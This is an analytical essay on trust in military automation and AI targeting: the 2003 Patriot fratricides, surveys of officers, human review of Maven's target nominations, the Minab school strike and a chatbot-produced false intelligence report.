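Respondents with above-average trust in AI followed it noticeably more often when they heard that it was fully tested. The description made less difference to those with below-average trust. If soldiers behave the same way, publishing a munition's test record may do least to persuade the people who trust it too little.

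Horowitz and Kahn argue that the general public is a fair stand-in for military personnel here, because fairly junior personnel would identify aircraft and there is no reason to expect them to differ from the public. This is doubtful, because a military crew works with a particular machine and its instructors may have spent months telling the crew to trust it.

People also check a machine against what they can see. In a 2022 simulation, 118 participants worked with a robot that assessed threats in 24 city scenes. They trusted its decision more when it matched the visible signs of danger. This is statistically sound, since an alarm is more likely to be true in an obviously dangerous place. But a sensor is most useful when it detects something its user cannot see. If the robot correctly reported a bomb in a street that looked safe, the person working with it would be inclined to doubt the warning.

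The researchers told half of the participants that the robot relied on physical evidence, such as weapons detected by sensors, and told the rest that it relied on psychological cues, such as facial expressions. Several measures of participants' general attitudes predicted trust better in the second group. When a machine is described as reading people's intentions, trust ratings may therefore reflect the person giving them more than the machine.

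### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-documented case of over-reliance in war involves the Patriot, an American air-defence system that can fire with little human involvement. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts eleven engagements by US Patriot units during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In nine, the units fired at Iraqi ballistic missiles, and in the other two they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, helped investigate the human side of both incidents.

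The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. A descending jet could meet the computer's criteria for such a missile. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, says that these criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq.

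The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because its transponder had lost power without warning the crew. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its operators could see little of the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired on the aircraft.

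According to the inquiry, the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on generic threats and neglected false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry listed the firing doctrine and the training among the contributory factors, along with the rules of engagement, the routing of aircraft and the faulty transponder.

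*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed their procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense". As far as the crew knew, waiting could have got them killed. Their superiors are easier to blame. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown that the Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but the training didn't cover this, so the crew could hardly have allowed for it.

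The second shooting followed an attempt to rely on the machine less. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how, after the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted to check each target again before firing. They kept the system in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it, but put the launchers on standby so that it could not fire at once. The system then reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready and destroyed the F/A-18.

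At that moment the Patriot was an autonomous weapon with people supervising it. The officer's mistake was one of prediction, because he either did not know or did not remember what his order would make the machine do. More suspicion of the machine would not obviously have saved the pilot, since a suspicious officer might also have wanted his launchers ready in case the missile was real. He needed to understand the system's modes well enough to see that his order would make it fire.

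An Army board recommended reprimanding him because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and based on hindsight. The Army's investigators also criticised the institution, calling the Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Michael Vane, the general who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation".

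That trust had built up over years. The Patriot's automatic mode descended from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly jets. The Army originally told Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. But during the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too quickly for people to control each step of the interception, so crews switched to it. Automatic mode seemed to work, and the Army was very pleased with the system after the war. Hawley says he warned developers in 1992 about relying on automatic mode, but that his warning had no effect.

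The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted 41,000 coalition flights in 2003 but only nine Patriot engagements of enemy missiles. It judged the Patriot's largely automatic operation poorly suited to a sky with so many friendly aircraft, although heavy missile attacks would have required it. It also found that the Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended and that none did any damage, which it called a substantial success. Crews who doubted every warning might have spared the three airmen, but might also have let through a missile that hit many more people.

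The same record can make a machine look reliable or unreliable, depending on what the errors are divided by. Two mistaken shootings in 41,000 flights is a failure rate of about 0.005%, but two in eleven engagements is 18%. The second figure is closer to what a crew needs to know when a missile symbol appears on its screen, although it leaves out false alarms at which nobody fired.

The board recommended giving operators more control over the system's main actions. According to Hawley, it also wanted training to include confusing scenarios and surprises not mentioned in briefings. Hawley himself called for more expert crews.

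### What service members say they trust

Other evidence suggests that soldiers are reluctant to trust machines. In 2017 the political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider reported on the specialists who direct air strikes for troops on the ground. According to a summary of the research by the Modern War Institute at West Point, these specialists preferred aircraft with a pilot on board when the troops were under fire. Some drone operators disputed the findings.

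The drones also had human pilots, who flew them remotely, so the preference can't show distrust of a machine's judgement about targets. It would be under-trust only if drones were just as good at supporting troops under fire, and we can't tell that from preferences alone.

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, surveyed nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about their trust in AI. The American armed forces draw their future generals and admirals from these colleges. Each officer read nine scenarios about a war in which US forces used a new AI-enhanced technology, and rated their trust in working with it from 1 to 5. The officers were not a representative sample, but Lushenko randomly varied nine of the technology's attributes, so he could see which ones changed their ratings.

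The officers trusted the technology more when

- it did something non-lethal, such as gathering intelligence;
- humans supervised it;
- it rarely misidentified targets;
- it kept civilian casualties low, protected friendly forces and helped the mission succeed;
- its use complied with international law.

The officers' trust dropped sharply when the technology carried out lethal operations autonomously. Legal compliance raised their trust even when the technology contributed more to the mission, and a lack of oversight lowered it even when they read that China or Russia was adopting such systems.

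Low civilian casualties and compliance with the law concern right conduct as well as performance. Lushenko defines trust predictively, as a belief that the technology will perform as expected, yet he concludes that moral considerations greatly influenced the officers' trust. This finding is consistent with his definition if the officers expected a good weapon to spare civilians and wanted evidence that it would. Their answers do not show that they thought a machine could care about civilians. Oversight and legal compliance also depend heavily on the people who use the weapon, so some of the officers' trust may have been in those people.

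People who care about civilian deaths can still disagree about when those deaths are acceptable. One officer would distrust a system that killed one or two thousand civilians to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers as the civilians it killed. Simpson and Müller would reject that exchange, and the law of proportionality sets no such rate. A villager who learned that an officer trusted a weapon on those terms would have little reason to trust it herself.

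Another officer wanted "precision above 95% accuracy" from strike systems that had no human to hold accountable. If he meant that a weapon should classify 95% of objects correctly, most of the objects it identified as targets could still be non-targets in places where targets are rare. He could therefore trust a weapon too much even if it met his standard.

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentified more targets, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission. He argues that the cadets accepted more errors for the sake of success, and he rejects the usual explanation that young people are naively optimistic about technology. If he is right, better information about the error rate might not change their minds.

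### How distrust and over-reliance can both be true

The officers' scepticism is compatible with the Patriot crews' obedience, because people can rely on a machine they doubt. In the first of Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, students who switched to the robot's answer were no more confident in it (48 out of 100 on average) than they had been in their own first answer (49). If asked afterwards, many could truthfully have said that they didn't trust the robot's answers much.

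A survey also gives people information that they would lack in battle. Lushenko's officers read how often a technology misidentified targets and how many civilians it would kill, and they could take their time. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, based on a symbol on a screen and the lack of a reply to their query. Their training had given them no reason to overrule the machine, and they would have risked their own lives by doing so.

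Doubt is even less effective in automatic mode, because a person who does nothing is relying on the machine. A sceptical supervisor who looks away for a minute relies on it as completely as one who trusts it.

The doubters and the operators may also be different people. Lushenko surveyed senior officers who will help decide which systems to adopt. Hawley found that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in Patriot crews. If junior officers share the cadets' views, operators may be more willing than their commanders to tolerate a machine's mistakes.

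Even a commander who acts on his doubts about a weapon may not reduce his unit's reliance on it by much. The standby order after the Tornado shootdown reflected distrust, but it left the batteries in automatic mode, so one misunderstood command removed the only safeguard. An army therefore cannot assume that its operators will catch a weapon's mistakes just because survey respondents are sceptical of it.

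Changing how operators work might work better. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Similar measures reduced over-trust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. However, participants in the drone task had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Time to think probably helps little when an operator has no other evidence to consider. The Patriot crew might have gained more from the missing codes and a working link to headquarters, which could have shown them that the object on their screen was a friendly aircraft.

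## Whether human approval removes the need for trust

An army that worries about its weapons, and about how readily its operators defer to them, can require a person to approve every strike. The software that proposes targets is then a decision-support system. On this view, it only needs to be useful, because a person can refuse if it proposes a school. Civilians still need someone to act rightly, but that someone is a human, who can care whether children live and whom a court can punish.

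American officials make this claim in public. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, commanders similarly distinguish between AI that supports the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to attacking it) and AI that controls it.

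Human approval largely removes the need for normative trust. If the screen shows a radar with a school beside it, the person approving the strike can refuse it, even though the software has no concept of a child. But she can refuse only for reasons she knows about. She still relies on the software not to omit the school, which is predictive trust. The more of the software's mistakes she would catch, the less of this trust she needs.

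### What a reviewer lets through

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 5%, or 50, are wrong. For simplicity, suppose also that the reviewer never rejects a good target.

| Reviewer catches | Wrong targets caught | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of errors | 40 | 10 | 1% |
| 20% of errors | 10 | 40 | 4% |

In general, if the software nominates *N* targets with an error rate *e*, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors, the number of wrong strikes is

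*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

Approval therefore makes the software's error rate irrelevant only if the reviewer catches every error. Otherwise, improving the software can prevent more mistakes than improving the reviewer. If only 1% of the nominations were wrong, the reviewer who catches 20% of errors would let 8 through, fewer than the careful reviewer lets through when 5% are wrong.

The number of targets matters as much. If the software nominates 10,000 targets at the same error rate, the careful reviewer approves 100 wrong ones. To approve only 10, she would have to catch 98% of the errors while reading ten times as many files.

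Real reviewers also reject good targets. A reviewer who rejected 80% of nominations at random would, on average, catch 40 of the 50 errors but also reject 760 of the 950 good targets. No commander would tolerate that for long. Reviewers have to know which nominations to doubt, while working for people who want most of them approved.

### Why the catch rate falls

The most obvious difficulty with human approval is time. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. This is the number of seconds in a day divided by a thousand, so it assumes that one person or team considers the targets one after another. Fifty teams working in parallel around the clock could spend 72 minutes on each target, and they could start reviewing targets before the war begins.

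The value of human approval depends on how much attention the army can give each target. If a proper check takes one person ten minutes, checking a thousand targets takes about 14 people working a twelve-hour shift. Another War on the Rocks article reports a claim by Project Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting programme, that targeting has accelerated to 5,000 targets in a single day. Checking that many would take about 70 people. An army that buys faster software without assigning enough people to check the targets is in effect choosing to spend less time on each one.

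Reviewers may also grow less alert when errors are rare. At a 5% error rate, a reviewer approves about 19 good targets for every wrong one she sees, and a better machine would make errors rarer still. Automation bias is another reason to expect reviewers to miss errors. In Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiments, it made participants reverse most of their answers when a robot disagreed. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, cites a report in the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel in Gaza often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that made errors as much as 10% of the time. A reviewer who approved every target would catch none of these errors, so at a 10% error rate a thousand nominations would lead to 100 wrong strikes.

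More time does not help a reviewer catch errors in the record itself if she has no independent information. Suppose that 30 of the 50 wrong nominations come from software that misread good data, and the other 20 come from outdated records. A reviewer who compares each nomination with the record might eventually catch all 30 misreadings, but she cannot catch the other 20 errors because those nominations match the record. Her catch rate cannot exceed 60%, however long she takes.

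A second reviewer helps only under the same condition. Two people who each catch 80% of errors independently would together let through only 2 of the 50. If both read the same file, the second will tend to miss what the first missed and may add little protection. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

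### Maven in the war with Iran

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, reviewers received a great many targets very quickly. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven began in 2017 as a project to sort drone footage. By 2026 it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and suggested munitions and lines of attack, and that a commander could then choose among the options on a screen.

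In late 2024, Palantir's Maven system began using Anthropic's Claude, the model at the centre of the later dispute over autonomous weapons. According to Klare, commanders could use Maven with Claude to list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and produce new lists within minutes of a strike. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) adds that the combined system drafted a legal justification for each strike. Claude may no longer be part of Maven, since Vincent (2026) reported in September, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that the Pentagon was about to finish replacing Anthropic's models in classified work. Maven itself is still growing, and Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) cites a Pentagon official who put its users at more than 100,000.

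American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and ran the campaign, said that AI tools sifted vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. He also said that humans kept the final authority over what to strike and when.

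These statements show that Maven helped choose targets and that officers were supposed to approve each one, but not how carefully they did so. None of these accounts gives the time reviewers spent on a typical target or the number of nominations they rejected, so outsiders cannot estimate the catch rate. Military Times reports that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time, according to Pentagon data. This figure shows how much depends on the people and other sources that come between a detection and a proposed target, but because of them it is not the error rate of Maven's nominations.

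Not everyone accepts even the basic facts. In *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, Iran's Mehr News Agency quotes a senator as having "no reason to believe" that AI was involved in targeting during the war, though she wanted to know for certain. Stanley and Cooper had publicly described its involvement in March.

The ranking raises a separate problem from the errors. A commander who works down a list ordered by strategic importance applies somebody else's priorities before her own, and she may never reach a less harmful option lower down. The first War on the Rocks article calls this a "triage trap". Whoever decided what should count in the ranking has made part of the moral judgement, so civilians have to trust them as well as the commander.

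### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, on land that had once been part of the compound. Most of what is known about how it became a target comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. They spoke to Bloomberg, whose investigation appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon has not released the inquiry's report, and when the article appeared in September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

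Accounts of the death toll differ. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In March, Military Times reported at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under twelve, citing UN and Iranian officials. Lyngaas cites Iranian state media for at least 168 *children* killed, so the same number has been reported both as the total death toll and as the number of children killed. Klare reports more than 170 dead, most of them students.

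American intelligence had classified the site as a military compound long before the war, and the classification stayed in the main database after the school opened. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by about 2017, and that the site had painted walls and a football pitch by 2018. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the database targeting staff used. Before the war, the site went into Maven with its outdated classification, and Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day.

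If the officials' account is right, an AI-enabled system processed the site and recommended it, but nobody has shown publicly that AI caused the misidentification, which was already in the record, or that a machine decided on the attack. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also concludes that the reporting does not establish that AI made an independent decision. It is also unknown whether Claude or some other part of Maven put the school on the list. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the source of the error, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that, in his opinion, a human made the final decision.

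If he is right, a person approved the strike and the approval did not protect the school. The officials' explanation is mostly that some of Central Command's personnel relied on Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected it to. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its deficiencies. The reviewers were therefore counting on a check that the company considered somebody else's job. They had over-trusted Maven on one particular task, and a general impression of how well it worked would not have corrected them.

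They also had little time. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and the administration wanted an overwhelming first blow. Hegseth had meanwhile cut the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm by roughly 90%, which left Central Command with one such specialist instead of ten. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. At ten minutes per target, that one specialist would have needed nearly fourteen twelve-hour days to review a thousand targets. The officials could not say whether a review would have led to a warning, but the teams' work included mapping the civilians around a target, and the school operated openly and had a website.

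Blaming people rather than software for Minab does not support the claim that civilians can rely on the person who gives final approval, whatever came before. Defenders of the software can fairly point out that armies bombed the wrong buildings long before Maven existed. In 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after analysts misidentified the target. Former officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame for Minab, because humans had kept the stale data. But on this account, the people who gave final approval did not catch an error other people had made years earlier.

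According to the Los Angeles Times, the UN mission concluded that American forces had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and it considered this worse than negligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The finding does not bind any court. But the mission treated verification as the attacker's duty, and a signature on a recommended target does not prove that anyone carried out that duty.

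### A false report about a Chinese ship

People can also properly approve an operation based on a false report. On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that American forces in the Middle East had nearly boarded a Chinese ship that spring because an intelligence report wrongly said it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. According to CNN's account, as relayed in Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's manifest into a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

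Officials looked at the report more closely and called the operation off when armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) and other outlets' stories repeat CNN's reporting, so they do not independently confirm it.

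If the story is accurate, the second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Commanders assume that someone has checked a report in the standard format. A rough note that read "the chatbot thinks this is nuclear equipment" would have prompted questions. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who never asked where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

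The episode also counts in favour of human approval, because people did stop the operation. But they caught the mistake very late, and Keating notes that nobody has explained how. We can't tell from one caught error how often people catch them, because nobody hears about false reports that go unnoticed. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* adds that, according to officials, the government has no single standard for checking AI output. Whether a commander receives a checked report may therefore depend on which office wrote it.

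### From approving strikes to monitoring them

While these events were raising doubts about human review, the Pentagon was planning for less of it. In April 2026 it revised its doctrine on how American forces choose targets, without announcing the change. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars and the progress of America's adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems".

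A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, and that "commanders remain in charge of every decision". This need not contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter is about the future. In that case, though, the assurance would no longer apply once the plan took effect. People could also disagree about which operational decisions are "critical".

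Approval and monitoring differ in what happens when the person does nothing. In the example of 1,000 nominations with 50 errors, suppose the reviewer who catches 80% of errors gets through only 600 files before the deadline. If each strike needs her approval, the 400 unread nominations don't lead to strikes, and about 6 wrong strikes take place. If she is only monitoring, those 400 strikes also go ahead, adding about 20 wrong strikes for a total of about 26. A weapon that a person only monitors is autonomous, as the Patriot was in automatic mode, so everything that testers have trouble proving about such weapons matters again.

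The doctrine does warn against over-reliance on AI without human oversight. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the laws of war. But it does not supply those guidelines, and the overdue revision of Directive 3000.09 had not supplied them by early December.

Britain has gone less far. Its defence officials are considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". That is a sensible reason to want faster weapons, but it has no bearing on how accurate their software is. A stronger argument comes from Ukraine, where Russian jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. Nobody can then approve the strike, so the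 drone either picks its own target or comes home or crashes. Semafor reports that drones there increasingly pick their own targets.

Hegseth's Autonomous Warfare Command is a less direct step. He announced it on 30 September 2026, and an internal memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January for nominating its first permanent commander (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command of this kind needs authority from Congress, though according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if no legislation came. Each service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers. The published mission statement does not mention dropping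 human approval, and remotely piloted drones would fit it too. But if the command succeeds, there will be far more machines for each person available to supervise them, and the pressure to stop approving strikes individually will grow.

### Mending the check or limiting the weapons

People who agree that the present check is weak draw one of two conclusions. The first is that armies should rebuild it. The War on the Rocks article, the source of the 86-second figure, argues that no military can keep its current form of oversight and also get the full benefit of AI, so allied governments should agree now on which judgements must stay human. In its example, an enemy commander is in secret ceasefire talks and is about to disappear. A lawyer can confirm that a strike would be lawful, but someone still has to decide whether it would be wise.

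For the rest, the article proposes using a second AI system as a "red team" to challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds before a person sees it. The process would also have to leave a record that investigators could follow, as they followed the analysts' reasoning after the Kabul strike. The article concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

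A red team that reads the same database would have missed the school in Minab. Several targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg that software should compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. This would give reviewers the independent information they lacked. In the earlier example, a check that exposed 15 of the 20 outdated records would raise the highest possible catch rate from 60% to 90%. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had caught some anomalies, but did not say how many it had missed.

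Reviewers would then rely on the new function. Central Command's personnel expected Maven to catch stale data even when that was not its function, and they will presumably expect it more now. The redesign can greatly reduce the number of wrong strikes, but it adds another machine whose error rate somebody has to know. An army could at least measure how well its people and software perform together by slipping known false targets into the queue and counting how many are approved. Airport security services test their screeners similarly, with false images of weapons.

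The other conclusion is that human review is not enough, so governments should limit the weapons. Hehir (2026) argues this in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty. She wants binding rules on where, when and how armies may use autonomous weapons, and supports the Red Cross's proposed ban on those that target people. She also points out that the law assesses proportionality strike by strike. A thousand strikes in a day might each be lawful and together kill thousands of civilians, and someone reviewing a single strike cannot object to the total.

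Hehir still sees a role for human judgement, since she also wants clear human responsibility for every targeting decision. Where good judgement is impossible, the first camp would help the reviewer keep up with the machine, but Hehir would not allow the machine to be used. The November 2026 conference left open whether any such limits would be binding.

Limits on autonomous weapons would not have saved the school in Minab. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that people give it, and as far as anyone has shown, people approved the ones used there. Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on the use of AI in the steps before them, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not restrict systems like Maven. A limit on the pace of strikes would address the problem more directly. An army could strike no more targets in a day than its staff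 had checked against a second, recent source. Commanders would object that this gives the enemy time to recover, which is a strong argument when the target is a missile battery about to fire but a much weaker one when it is a building whose file nobody had updated in about ten years.
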